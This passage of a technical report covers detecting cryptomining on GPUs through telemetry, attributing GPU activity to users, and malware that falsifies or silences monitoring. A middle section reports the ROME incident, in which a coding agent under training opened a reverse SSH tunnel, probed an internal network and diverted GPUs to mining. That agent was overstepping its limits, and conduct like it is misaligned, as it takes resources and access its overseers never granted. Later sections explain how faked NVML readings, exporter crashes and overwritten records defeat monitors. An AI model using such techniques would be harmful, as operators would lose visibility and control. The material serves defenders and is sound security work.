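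| Data copying | Repeated copies to the server's main memory | 0% | 33.6 W | 210 MHz |
| Memory attack | Repeated reads of the same memory rows | 100% | 237 W | 2,520 MHz |

The stand-in miner's power draw was about twice the idle level and very steady, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of the average. Its temperature settled at 35.2°C, 5.4 degrees above idle. Benda and colleagues describe the combination of raised power, high clock speeds and zero utilization as unlike any legitimate workload. They attribute this combination to mining code that uses the GPU without appearing in the utilization reading.

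Their own inference recording undermines this claim, because it also had zero utilization, a high clock speed and power below 90 watts. The main difference was PCIe traffic. The stand-in miner sent 41 kilobytes a second to the server, compared with 627 for inference. These traffic readings are questionable, because the data-copying test averaged only 603 kilobytes a second even though its program repeatedly copied one gigabyte at a time. At that speed, a single copy would take almost half an hour.

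The stand-in miner is a poor substitute for a real one. It did no hashing, and although Benda and colleagues say it used the same matrix-multiplication code as the training test, it drew only a quarter as much power. If it had computed without pause, its utilization should have been close to 100 percent, as the load from Tanana's miners was. It was probably doing very little work while the GPU kept its clocks high.

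Benda and colleagues plotted the readings and found that the six conditions formed separate groups, although the first 30 seconds of training overlapped with inference. They did not test a detector on new recordings, so they report neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. The stand-in miner's recording contains 59,840 values, all from one five-minute run on one model of GPU, so a classifier trained on it could learn to recognize the peculiarities of that run rather than mining.

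Benda and colleagues also requested exclusive access to a GPU for each program, because in earlier recordings on shared GPUs, other users' jobs had raised the supposedly idle GPU's utilization to 99 percent. A security team on a shared cluster would have to deal with this interference.

### NVIDIA's mining classifier

NVIDIA includes a ready-made mining detector in Morpheus, its software for building security tools. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* describes a classifier that distinguishes mining and GPU malware from ordinary work such as AI training. NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* applies it to nvidia-smi data, including memory use, utilization, temperature, power and clock speeds. The classifier gives a probability that the GPU is mining at each moment in the log, and the example labels anything above 50 percent as mining.

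The example runs on a log known to contain mining, and the output changes from "false" to "true" partway through. NVIDIA does not give error rates, and it warns that mining looks similar to other valid workloads. The classifier judges each moment separately, so it does not measure how steady the load is over time, which was one of Tanana's most useful measures. Its inputs also include fixed properties of the card, such as maximum clock speeds. If most of the mining examples in the training data came from one GPU model, the classifier could partly learn to recognize that GPU model.

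A separate NVIDIA product for monitoring data-center networks can pass GPU counters to a mining detector. An administrator has to turn on collection of these counters during setup, according to NVIDIA's *UFM Cyber-AI Documentation* (2025).

### How mining compares with other heavy work

The table gives the readings that each workload should produce, based on the kind of calculation involved. Individual programs can differ.

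| Workload | GPU utilization | Power | Tensor cores | Memory interface | Traffic to the host | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-limited mining | Near 100% | Moderate to high | Idle | Very busy | Very low | Almost none |
| Arithmetic-limited mining | Near 100% | High | Idle | Almost idle | Very low | Almost none |
| Steady training | Near 100% | High | Busy | Busy | Regular batches of data | Repeating steps, with pauses to save |
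| Batch inference | Moderate to near 100% | Moderate to high | Busy | Busy | Inputs and results; low for text | Varies with the batches |
| Scientific simulation | Often near 100% | Moderate to high | Often idle | Often busy | Low until it saves results | Repeating steps, often steady |

A utilization threshold cannot distinguish mining from training or simulation. Xiao and colleagues ran 80 harmless tasks, and 36 of them used more than 99 percent of the GPU. A power threshold cannot distinguish arithmetic-limited mining from training, or memory-limited mining from inference or simulation.

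Steady GPU use is a more useful sign of mining because AI work usually has phases. In *Seeing is believing*, Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026) note that training and inference both have recurring phases, such as when a recommendation model's memory utilization climbs and then drops sharply. But slow sampling can make these phases look as flat as mining. For example, 30-second averages would have hidden the seven-second cycle that Sheinberg and colleagues recorded.

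Tensor-core activity should separate mining from most modern training and inference. Neither Tanana nor Benda and colleagues used it, and NVIDIA's example classifier doesn't take it as an input. DCGM Exporter records it by default, so a team could look for GPUs assigned to AI work that draw a lot of power for an hour with almost no tensor-core activity. The team would first have to test this rule on its own jobs, because some training in older number formats doesn't use the tensor cores.

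Scientific simulation is the hardest workload to distinguish from mining. A simulation on one GPU can repeat the same calculation for hours, leave the tensor cores idle and send little to the host. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) includes 36 mining runs but groups them with simulations, graphics and idle GPUs as "non-ML" work. The paper's classifier predicts whether a GPU is training a model, so its overall accuracy of 98.2 percent does not show how well it would distinguish a miner from a simulation.

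### When the GPU should be idle

A team that knows a GPU should be idle can avoid most of these comparisons, because it can tell that something is wrong without identifying the program. *STRIKE* (2026), a survey of cybercrime, lists unusual processor or GPU activity on an idle system as a common sign of cryptojacking.

Even the default polling interval of 30 seconds is fast enough to detect cryptomining. A miner that runs for an hour appears in about 120 readings, so an alert can require ten minutes of high activity and still catch it. On an L40S that idles at 45 watts, a threshold of 200 watts would catch a miner that drew as much power as the memory-heavy program in Benda and colleagues' experiment, but not one that drew only 87 watts.

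The running energy total can help detect less intensive mining. A miner that adds an average of 40 watts uses almost one extra kilowatt-hour a day, however unevenly it spreads the work. The operator can compare the total with the same GPU's normal idle energy use.

It is hard to know which GPUs should be idle, so a reliable alert depends on an accurate record of approved work. An administrator may be running a hardware test, or a researcher may have started a program outside the scheduler. A language-model server waiting for requests may also keep the clocks and power above their idle levels.

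### When the GPU should be busy

High utilization and power are normal on a busy GPU. A user with a valid reservation may mine instead of running the approved job, and the scheduler's record will still look correct. The AI agent ROME created a similar problem when it diverted GPUs from its own training to mining. To detect mining in such cases, a team has to know what the approved work normally looks like.

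Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 public apps on platforms that run other people's AI applications. They found mining code in 43 apps, or about one in 22,600, with 42 on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. They examined the apps' code and files, so their count doesn't show whether GPU readings would have exposed the miners. But with miners this rare, even a low false-positive rate could produce far more false alarms than real detections.

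A miner can also share a GPU with legitimate work, so the readings combine the two. Xiao and colleagues tested this by running a miner alongside 16 other programs. Their magnetic detector caught more than 96.5 percent of the mining samples when the other program reduced the hash rate by less than 79 percent. With more demanding programs, it caught fewer than half. In other tests, across 14 GPU models, it had an average detection rate of 98.6 percent and a false-positive rate below 0.7 percent. Ordinary telemetry is much less detailed, and the utilization reading could stay at 100 percent with or without the miner. The clearest sign might be that the approved job takes longer than usual.

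Running below full power makes a miner harder to notice but reduces its income. A miner at 20 percent of its normal hash rate earns about 20 percent as much. When Xiao and colleagues tested miners that worked only part of the time, their detector caught more than 81 percent of samples until the miners were idle about 77 percent of the time. They consider mining with more idle time than that unprofitable and less worrying for the victim.

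That argument is weaker for stolen computing power. A cryptojacker doesn't pay for the electricity or the GPUs, so even a low income may be worth having. A hundred GPUs mining at 20 percent of full speed would earn as much as 20 at full speed. The owner loses less per GPU, but the intruder still has access to the servers and may be able to do more than mine cryptocurrency.

Network records offer separate evidence, because a miner usually has to receive new work and send back its results. In *MineShark*, Xi, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed a method to detect mining from network traffic across large organizations. They note that fixed rules and inspection of message contents struggle with new or encrypted mining traffic, whereas learning-based methods can look for patterns without reading the contents. A team could check a job's network traffic when its GPU readings look unusually steady.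 It could also compare the two records in case an intruder who controls the server has altered the GPU readings.

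## Tracing GPU activity to a person, and the ROME mining incident

Even a correct mining alert identifies a GPU, not the person who started the miner. NVML and DCGM can narrow the search to a process, and sometimes to a container or a job. To find the person, investigators have to match the GPU readings to other records by time or a shared identifier.

### The chain from a GPU to a person

| Link | Example | Where the record comes from |
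|---|---|---|
| GPU or MIG instance | GPU 3 on server 17 | NVML and DCGM |
| Process | 48977 | NVML, or DCGM with extra permissions |
| Operating-system account | root | The operating system |
| Container | A notebook container | The operating system, or DCGM Exporter on Kubernetes |
| Scheduled job | Job 88213 | The scheduler, or DCGM if someone gives it the job's ID |
| Credential | An access token or login key | Login and audit records |
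| Person or software agent | A researcher, or a coding agent | Staff records, interviews, or the agent's action log |

A label such as "GPU 3" is only a position in one server's list, so it is safer to record the GPU's permanent identifier, its UUID. The UUID does not appear on the board, so a technician who has to find the card needs the serial number that nvidia-smi reports, which NVIDIA says matches the printed one.

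Tracing a process to an account relies on information from the operating system. Linux keeps a folder of information about each running process, including its owner, command line and control group. The control group usually identifies the container or, on clusters that use the Slurm scheduler, the job. Linux removes the folder when the process ends, so a team investigating a 3 a.m. alert the next morning may have the process ID in its GPU records but no way to look it up, unless it saved the other details at the time.

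### Process lists and per-process utilization

NVML's process list covers only the moment of the query. NVIDIA documents four items for each process: its ID, the GPU memory it holds, and two numbers that identify its partition if the GPU uses Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). MIG divides one GPU into as many as seven isolated hardware partitions. The nvidia-smi command adds the program's name and a letter for the type of work, such as "C" for computing, but not the user or job.

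Per-process memory use can reveal a second program on a busy GPU. If a training job holds 60 gigabytes and a miner holds 4, the total for the whole GPU is 64, which looks like a slightly larger training job, but the process list shows two separate entries.

A separate NVML function reports how much each process uses the GPU. Each sample contains a process ID, a time in microseconds, and utilization percentages for the SMs, memory, video encoder and video decoder. The driver keeps recent samples in a buffer, and a monitoring program can request those recorded since its last query. NVIDIA's *vGPU Utilization and Accounting* describes a version for GPUs shared among virtual machines. That version returns samples only for processes that did some work in the last sample period, so a process that holds memory but does nothing would be missing.

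The utilization figures for individual processes may not add up to the figure for the whole GPU. In *Question*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that they added up to more. The user could not find a documented sampling period for the process figures, and different sampling periods would explain the mismatch. The figures can still show which process is using the GPU most, but they are a weak basis for calculating each user's exact share.

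### Accounting mode

NVML's accounting mode keeps a record of each process after it ends, which makes it useful for investigating activity that has already stopped. According to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*, the mode is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. NVIDIA says it does not slow the GPU down. The record includes the process's peak memory use, its utilization over its lifetime, and its running time, which stays at zero until the process ends.

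The utilization figure can mislead an investigator. NVIDIA's *nvmlAccountingStats_t* defines it as the percentage of the process's lifetime in which one or more programs were running on the GPU. Read literally, that includes programs belonging to other processes. In the forum post *How nvmlReturmlDeviceGetAccountingStats figure out gpuUtilization if more than one processes run*, a user reports a test in which other processes on the same GPU strongly affected one process's figure, which supports this reading. The record for an idle notebook that shared a GPU with a miner could therefore show nearly 100 percent utilization, and the notebook's owner could come under suspicion.

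The records are also easy to lose. The driver keeps them in a fixed-size buffer and overwrites the oldest first. If the buffer holds 4,000 records and a script starts one GPU process every second, an earlier record lasts about 67 minutes. An intruder could run such a script without administrator rights to push a miner's record out of the buffer. If the operating system reuses a process ID, NVML returns only the record of the process that ended last.

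All records disappear if an administrator turns accounting off or the driver unloads. NVIDIA recommends persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. Without it, the driver could unload when the last GPU program ends, erasing the records. A monitoring program should therefore copy each record to another machine soon after the process ends.

### DCGM job statistics

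DCGM can combine readings from several GPUs into one summary for a process or a job. A client program has to turn this on before the work starts, so turning it on after an alert will not show what happened earlier. For a job summary, the scheduler's startup script passes DCGM a job ID and a group of GPUs, and another script signals to DCGM when the job ends. NVIDIA recommends collecting the summary at that point.

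The job ID is whatever the user or script provides. DCGM also does not stop other programs from using the GPUs in the group, which NVIDIA leaves to the operating system. A job summary therefore covers all activity on those GPUs between the two notifications, including activity that was not part of the job.

The summary for a single process has a similar problem. In NVIDIA's example, only five figures describe the process: its start time, end time, running time, peak memory and number of conflicting processes. The energy, power, utilization, clock speeds and error counts describe the whole GPU during the process's lifetime. If a miner and a training program share a GPU for the same hour, both summaries include the same energy figure. The count of conflicting processes is useful for spotting when the whole-GPU figures may include someone else's work.

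### Pod labels in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and a program called the kubelet manages the pods on each server. NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPUs in Kubernetes with DCGM* explains how DCGM Exporter queries the kubelet to find which pod each GPU is assigned to. The Exporter then adds the pod's name and namespace to that GPU's readings. A namespace is a division of the cluster that often belongs to one team.

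These labels record which pod a GPU is assigned to, not who is using it. Kubernetes (2020) describes the same interface as a way to associate GPU readings with the pods and containers to which Kubernetes assigned the GPU. If someone logs in to the server directly and starts a miner outside Kubernetes, the readings still carry the name of the pod that has the GPU, so the label points to the wrong user.

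The option is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. An example deployment file in NVIDIA's *dcgm-exporter* turns it on, runs the Exporter as root, and gives it read-only access to the kubelet's folder. Pod labels often outlast the other records because the monitoring database stores them with every reading. Prometheus keeps data for 15 days by default.

| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts | Privileges needed |
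|---|---|---|---|
| NVML process list | Process ID, memory held and MIG instance; nvidia-smi adds the program's name | Only while the process is using the GPU | Usually none on the server itself |
| NVML per-process utilization | Recent SM, memory and video use by process ID | Until newer samples replace it in the driver's buffer | Usually none on the server itself |
| NVML accounting mode | Running time, peak memory and lifetime utilization | Until newer records replace it, the driver unloads, or an administrator clears it | Administrator rights to turn it on or clear it |
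| DCGM job statistics | Times, peak memory and whole-GPU readings for a process or job | Until the host engine discards the data or restarts | For process data, a host engine with administrator rights, or accounting turned on beforehand |
| DCGM Exporter pod labels | The pod, namespace and container assigned to the GPU | As long as the monitoring database keeps its readings | Access to the kubelet's records |

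### Where the chain breaks

Linux can number the processes in each container separately. A miner might be process 37 inside its container and process 48977 on the server. NVML gives a monitoring program on the server the number 48977, so searching the container's own logs for it finds nothing. Linux records both numbers, but only while the process is running. The account name may not help either, because many containers run their programs as root.

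**MIG.** Accounting mode is unavailable on a GPU that uses MIG, and nvidia-smi does not report GPU utilization there. The process list still gives the partition, and DCGM's profiling counters can measure each partition separately. In an NVIDIA example, a GPU with 98 SMs available for partitioning had two partitions of 42 SMs each. A test program kept each partition about 98.6 percent active, which gave 84.5 percent for the whole GPU:

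(2 × 42 / 98) × 98.6% = 84.5%

If only one partition had been busy, the whole-GPU reading would have been about 42 percent, whichever partition it was. A team with only this reading cannot tell which user was active. With readings for each partition, MIG makes attribution easier than ordinary sharing does, provided that each partition has one user. Attribution also depends on working labels. In *Dcgm-exporter in gke doesnot gives pods,namespace,container names in metrics of mig*, a user of Google's Kubernetes service found partition numbers in the readings but empty pod, namespace and container labels. One user's setup does not establish a general fault, but a team should check its own labels before it needs them.

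**Time-sharing.** A GPU can also switch rapidly between programs without dividing its hardware. With Kubernetes' *time slicing*, for example, two containers can share one GPU this way. A reading for the whole GPU then covers both, and attaching each container's name to a copy of that reading does not separate their work. In a forum thread titled *DCGM-Exporter*, a user reported identical readings for every pod sharing a GB10, an NVIDIA Blackwell product. DCGM does not support the GB10, so the thread is poor evidence about data-center GPUs. Better evidence comes from *feat(dcgm-exporter): expose per-pod GPU util config in ClusterPolicy* (zbennett10, 2026), a code change proposed in March 2026 to add SM utilization for each pod when programs take turns on a GPU. The per-process readings that NVIDIA added to DCGM-Exporter two months later may also help, but only on clusters that have updated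 and turned them on.

**Short-lived processes.** A process list saved every 30 seconds misses most processes that last 10 seconds, just as utilization readings do. If someone splits a long task into many short processes, the saved lists may show only some of them, each with a different process ID. Accounting mode can fill the gaps if the team copies its records before the driver overwrites them.

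**Shared service accounts.** Companies often create a service account for an automated system, such as one that starts training jobs when a researcher submits new code. The scheduler then lists the same account for everyone's jobs. Kubernetes has a similar problem because one of its controllers often creates the pod after a user requests a larger task. An investigator has to find the user's original request in the audit log, if the company keeps one.

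A language model inference server usually handles many users' requests in one process, so all the users share one process ID, one account and one pod. The server groups requests into batches, and the GPU reads the model's weights once for the whole batch. Only the server's request log can connect a burst of activity to a particular user, but the GPU readings still do not measure that user's share of the work.

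### From one alert to five possible explanations

Suppose DCGM Exporter shows that GPU 3 on a server has drawn 310 watts since 02:10, with high SM activity and almost no tensor-core activity. The pod label is "notebook-7", and the namespace belongs to a company's computer-vision team. The team has approval to use the GPU for training.

An analyst runs nvidia-smi on the server at 02:30 and finds two processes named "python", one using 60 gigabytes of memory and the other using 4. Per-process utilization shows that the smaller one, process 48977, is doing nearly all the work. Linux's record for that process lists the account "root", a command that runs a script from a temporary folder, and notebook-7's container, which matches the container in the GPU readings.

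The analyst has all this information because the process is still running. If it had ended at 02:25, the pod label would remain and accounting mode might have kept the process ID and peak memory, but the command line would be gone.

The Kubernetes audit log shows that the company's notebook service created the pod. The service uses one account to create pods for everybody, so the analyst checks the service's own log. It shows that a researcher opened the notebook at 18:40 the previous evening. At least five explanations are still possible:

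- The researcher started the miner.
- A colleague started it, because the team shares access to its notebooks.
- An intruder stole the researcher's access token.
- A coding agent that the researcher left running started it.
- A software package that the researcher installed contained it.

The GPU readings could be identical in all five cases. While the miner is running, the analyst can check which process started it, since a package installer, a shell and a coding agent would each appear as a different parent process. Login records could show that someone used a token from an unfamiliar address, and the notebook's history could contain the command that started the script. If the researcher was using an agent, its action log should show whether it issued that command. Until the analyst has checked these records, the pod label is a reason to talk to the researcher but not proof of misconduct.

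### The ROME incident

Teams affiliated with Alibaba faced this problem when ROME, a coding agent they were training, used their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. They described the incident in a December 2025 technical report, *Let It Flow*, but did not say when it happened.

ROME is a language model that can write code, run commands and use other software tools. The teams trained it partly by reinforcement learning. In each episode, ROME received a task and issued commands in a sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what it could reach. A separate step scored the result, and the training system used the scores to update the model. The teams' sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once and limits each one's network access.

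The first sign of trouble was a burst of security violations from the training servers, which Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some resembled cryptomining. The team met urgently and treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident. It first suspected a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

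That was a reasonable starting point because cryptomining and internal probing are common after a break-in, and the firewall could identify the servers but not what had caused a program on them to open a connection. However, the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found the commands that led to the traffic in the model's logs for those episodes, issued by the agent. The task instructions did not include these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

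In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Because the inside machine makes the first connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop the outside machine from sending traffic back through the tunnel. The team also found that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining, and described the behavior as one of the "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning.

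The team had to match times, but that alone would not have identified the episode responsible. If 1,000 episodes were in progress when the firewall raised an alert, all of them would match. The server's address could reduce that number, and repeated matches would make coincidence less likely. The strongest evidence was in the logs, which connected particular commands to the traffic. The published account does not include those logs, so outside readers have to rely on the team's interpretation. It also does not say how many GPUs the agent used, how long the mining lasted, or which currency it mined.

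In response, the team collected examples of unsafe behavior and created tasks with hidden security traps. It then produced examples of the same kinds of tasks without the unsafe actions and used them for further training.

### What GPU readings could have added

*Let It Flow* does not mention GPU counters. The "system telemetry" that the team compared with the firewall alerts may or may not have included them, so any assessment of their value in this case is inference.

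The GPUs were already assigned to an approved training job, so a rule that flagged activity on unassigned GPUs would have missed the mining. A pod label or scheduler record would probably have identified the training job correctly, but that would not have explained the mining.

High utilization would not have been suspicious either. In the training system the team describes, many GPUs generate the agent's responses. Demand on these GPUs peaks just after the model receives new weights, then falls until only a few slow episodes remain. During this quiet period, the system can move some of the GPUs to a short burst of training and then return them. Normal utilization would therefore rise and fall sharply, and a miner that ran during a quiet period might even have looked like improved efficiency.

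Tensor-core activity could have been more useful, because heavy work that left the tensor cores idle would have been unusual at any stage of this cycle. But a busy model on the same GPU would have masked the mining, and mining that lasted only a few minutes would not have triggered a rule that required an hour of unusual readings.

The process list might have given the clearest warning. A training system starts a known set of processes on each GPU, so a monitoring program could report any others. This check would work even if the miner drew little power. It would be less useful if the agent's coding tasks also ran GPU programs, because new processes would then be normal. The published account does not say whether the tasks did.

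The firewall detected traffic that resembled mining, and GPU records could have confirmed that heavy computation was happening at the same time. Energy totals and accounting records could then have helped the team estimate how much computing time it had lost. GPU data would have revealed little about the network probing or the SSH tunnel, because neither needs a GPU.

GPU counters could not have shown whether ROME or an outside intruder started the miner, because the process, server and job could have been the same in both cases. The agent's own GPU activity was also hard to separate by episode. A proxy collected model requests from the sandboxes and sent them to shared inference workers, so one process on a GPU could be generating commands for many episodes.

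The agent's action log settled the question, but investigators rarely have such a complete record of a human employee's actions. To use such a record, they have to match it to the GPU records. If each logged command includes the time, server and container, they can trace an unexpected GPU process to the episode that launched it.

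## Malware that falsified GPU readings, and a flaw that silenced them

GPU readings can help trace a miner only if they are accurate. In late October 2026, Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the software company Elastic, observed an attack in which miners ran on GPUs while monitoring tools reported 0 percent utilization. The attackers had installed a modified version of NVML. Three months earlier, NVIDIA had disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter that let outsiders cut off the readings without breaking into the server.

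### The SANSAR mining operation

The attackers got in through Ray, open-source software that spreads Python programs across a cluster, which AI teams use for training and data processing. Ray has a service that accepts jobs and runs them. Outsiders could reach that service on this system, so the attackers could run their own commands by submitting them as jobs.

Some of these jobs ran nvidia-smi and sent a list of the GPUs to an outside server, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), which summarizes Elastic's report. The attackers then opened a remote shell and added a login key so they could return. After gaining administrator rights, they installed separate mining programs for the CPU and the GPUs, along with SANSAR, a control program that took commands over the Tor anonymity network. They also installed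 a rootkit that hid selected processes, files and network connections from the operating system's own tools. The rootkit was in the server's boot image, so it could load again after a restart.

The modified NVML library hid the GPU activity from nvidia-smi and similar tools by returning 0 percent utilization, a random temperature between 36 and 46°C, and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts. It also filtered information about running processes.

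These values would defeat several checks that work when readings are true. An alert for unassigned GPUs that draw more than 200 watts would never go off. NVIDIA's mining classifier takes its inputs from nvidia-smi, so it would be classifying false data. Comparing the GPU's process list with the expected processes might have exposed ROME's mining, but it would miss this malware's miner if the library had removed it from the list.

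Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes an earlier mining campaign that also spread through exposed Ray clusters. The attackers kept CPU use to about 60 percent and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. SANSAR's operators went further and changed the readings from NVIDIA's own library, which many other monitoring tools rely on.

### Contradictions in the false readings

The false values were not very consistent with each other. An idle L40S drew about 45 watts in Benda and colleagues' recordings, so 100 to 200 watts at 0 percent utilization would be suspicious on that card. The right threshold depends on the GPU model and its state, because the same card drew 87 watts at 0 percent reported utilization during the stand-in mining test.

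Random values also change too quickly. If the library picks each reading uniformly at random from the range, consecutive power readings differ by 33 watts on average and consecutive temperature readings by 3.3°C. An idle GPU draws steady power, and its heat sink cannot warm from 37 to 45°C and cool down again within two seconds. A team that reads the temperature every second could set an alert for physically impossible changes. At the Exporter's default interval of 30 seconds, the jumps are weaker evidence because a real GPU has more time to warm or cool.

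A team can also check readings that the malware may not have falsified, such as clock speed, PCIe traffic and the running energy total. If only the momentary power reading is false, it won't match the energy total. Over an hour, a GPU drawing 700 watts uses 2.52 million joules, compared with 540,000 at 150 watts. But an attacker who falsifies every reading consistently will pass all of these checks, so a team also needs measurements from outside the server.

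### Which readings depend on NVML

| Source | Does it pass through NVML on the server? | Can an intruder with administrator rights on the server alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| nvidia-smi | Yes | Yes, as SANSAR's operators did |
| DCGM and DCGM Exporter | Many readings do | Yes |
| Readings already stored in a database on another machine | They did when collected | Not without access to that machine |
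| Linux's list of processes | No | Yes, as the rootkit did |
| A training job's own record of its speed | No | Yes |
| Records from a separate firewall | No | Not without access to the firewall |
| Power reading from the server's management controller | No | Possibly |
| Power meter in the rack | No | Not without access to the meter |

The Hacker News names nvidia-smi as an example of an affected tool, but it is not clear whether SANSAR also falsified DCGM's readings. DCGM's library sits on top of NVML, so false values could reach DCGM and everything that depends on it, including the Exporter, the database and the alerts.

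The modified library would affect DCGM's readings only if the DCGM host engine loaded it and it altered the functions that DCGM calls. A host engine that started before the attack would normally keep using the copy of NVML it had already loaded, and one in a container may load a different file from the one nvidia-smi uses. The profiling counters could also be affected, because NVML's GPM interface provides many of the same measurements on Hopper and later GPUs.

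A team can look for this kind of tampering by comparing nvidia-smi with DCGM over the same period. If one shows an idle GPU and the other a busy one, something is wrong, but both may be false even when they agree.

### Checking the power draw from outside

An out-of-band reading is taken outside the monitored server's operating system. Power is a good thing to measure this way because the miners' electricity has to pass through the server's power supply, whatever NVML reports.

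Suppose a server has eight GPUs that each draw 700 watts while mining, for a total of 5.6 kilowatts. If SANSAR's false readings were spread evenly between 100 and 200 watts, they would average 150 watts per GPU. The eight GPUs would then appear to draw 1.2 kilowatts, which is 4.4 kilowatts less than they actually draw.

A meter at the rack measures the whole server, not just the GPUs. If the processors, fans, network cards and power conversion use another 2 kilowatts, the meter shows 7.6 kilowatts where the operator would expect 3.2. In practice the gap may be slightly larger, because the real heat makes the fans speed up and use more power.

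The size of the gap is

gap = number of GPUs with false readings × (true average power − reported average power)

It shrinks if the miner uses fewer GPUs, draws less power or runs for only part of the time. The next table assumes a false reading that averages 150 watts on each GPU the miner uses, and true readings on the others.

| Mining activity | True average power | Reported average power | Gap |
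|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs at 700 watts | 5.60 kW | 1.20 kW | 4.40 kW |
| Eight GPUs at 237 watts | 1.90 kW | 1.20 kW | 0.70 kW |
| One GPU at 700 watts | 0.70 kW | 0.15 kW | 0.55 kW |
| Eight GPUs at 700 watts for a fifth of the time, and at 70 watts otherwise | 1.57 kW | 1.20 kW | 0.37 kW |
| Eight GPUs at 150 watts | 1.20 kW | 1.20 kW | None |

An operator would notice a gap only if it exceeded the normal error in the power estimate. The 5 percent error in NVIDIA's power readings amounts to 280 watts for eight GPUs at 700 watts each, and estimating the power used by the processors and fans adds more error. If the total estimate can be off by 500 watts, the 4.4-kilowatt gap is obvious, the 0.55-kilowatt gap is borderline, and the 0.37-kilowatt gap is too small to notice.

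Small gaps are harder to see when one meter covers several servers. If four servers share a meter and each estimate is off by 500 watts, the combined error is about 1 kilowatt when the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel out, and 2 kilowatts when they are all in the same direction. With an error of 2 kilowatts, eight GPUs at 237 watts could escape notice, though the first case in the table would still stand out.

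Because each card's error is consistent, operators can do better by comparing each server with its own history. The relationship between reported GPU power and the meter reading should stay fairly stable for a given kind of work. Both measurements have to cover the same period, so a team can compare hourly averages. A sudden change is a reason to inspect the machine but doesn't prove mining, because a broken sensor, a failing fan or a record that assigns the meter to the wrong server could also cause it.

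The comparison detects only false readings. If a user mines on an approved GPU without tampering with NVML, the reported power will match the meter's reading.

Many servers also report power data through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. The BMC runs independently of the main operating system, so a modified NVML library does not change its power reading. But an attacker may be able to take over the BMC as well. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that nearly 25,000 of the BMCs that the security company Lava found online revealed data derived from passwords without a login. Readings from a meter with its own network and passwords are safer evidence.

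The magnetic sensor that Xiao and colleagues built also takes measurements outside the server's software. Unlike a power meter, it can detect the repeating pattern of mining, but someone has to attach one to each machine, whereas many racks already have power meters.

### A flaw that can silence DCGM Exporter

An attacker can also keep GPU activity out of the records by stopping the readings. On July 28, 2026, NVIDIA published a security bulletin on CVE-2026-47483, a flaw in DCGM Exporter that Lava had reported. Anyone who could reach the Exporter's performance debugging pages could use them without logging in. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) explains that enough simultaneous requests could use up the Exporter's memory and crash it.

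The flaw has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists a high impact on availability, a low impact on confidentiality and no impact on integrity. An attacker could therefore use the flaw to stop the readings and learn some information, but not to change the readings. The official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), also gives denial of service and information disclosure as the possible results.

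The severity in practice depends on where the Exporter runs. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter* rates the flaw medium but warns that a prolonged attack could destabilize the whole server. The attack's pressure on memory and processors could also slow AI work on the server, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Lava flags NVIDIA DCGM flaw exposing AI GPU servers*. Lava crashed the Exporter in a controlled environment and did not attack any of the public systems it found. OpenCVE's record from the day of publication listed no known exploitation.

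Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found about 2,100 servers with a public DCGM Exporter that required no login. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organizations and reported more than 12,000 different GPUs. Lava estimated that the hardware was worth over $100 million.

These figures describe servers with public readings. Only about a quarter of them, roughly 525, also had public debugging pages. Lava's researchers first assumed that the operators had misconfigured these servers, but then found the same pages in NVIDIA's unmodified official container. The security company Aqua Security had reported the same kind of exposure in other monitoring software in *300,000 Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks*, which notes that most Prometheus components turn the debugging pages on by default.

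Lagonsin reports that version 4.8.2 of the Exporter fixes the flaw, but AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions up to and including 4.8.2 as affected. Operators running 4.8.2 should check NVIDIA's bulletin or install a later version. Lava also recommends blocking access from the public internet so that only approved monitoring systems can reach the Exporter.

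AMD determined that a flaw in its equivalent program could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration without logging in, though only where an operator had installed the program from its Debian package. An intruder can do more with a monitoring program that can change settings than with one that can only read them.

### Why missing data needs its own alert

If the Exporter crashes, it sends no new readings to compare with a threshold, so an alert for high power does not go off. The line on a dashboard stops, but an administrator who looks only at active alerts sees nothing wrong.

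A crash can also reset an alert's timer. Suppose a rule requires ten minutes of high power and the Exporter crashes after eight. Once Prometheus treats the last reading as out of date, the condition is no longer true, and the ten minutes start over when the Exporter returns. An intruder can therefore avoid this alert without keeping the Exporter down all night.

Prometheus records whether each attempt to fetch readings succeeded, so a team can detect an outage by setting an alert for two or three failed fetches in a row. This alert won't catch all missing data, because the Exporter may still respond when one GPU has disappeared from its output or one field is blank. The team therefore also needs a list of the GPUs and fields it expects from each server. If a server should report eight GPUs and reports seven, the missing one should trigger an alert even though the fetch succeeded.

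Old values need a separate check, because a stalled collection could leave the same number in place for a long time. The team can detect this from the sample timestamps if it has access to them. Otherwise, it can check the running energy total, which should keep rising as long as the GPU has power.

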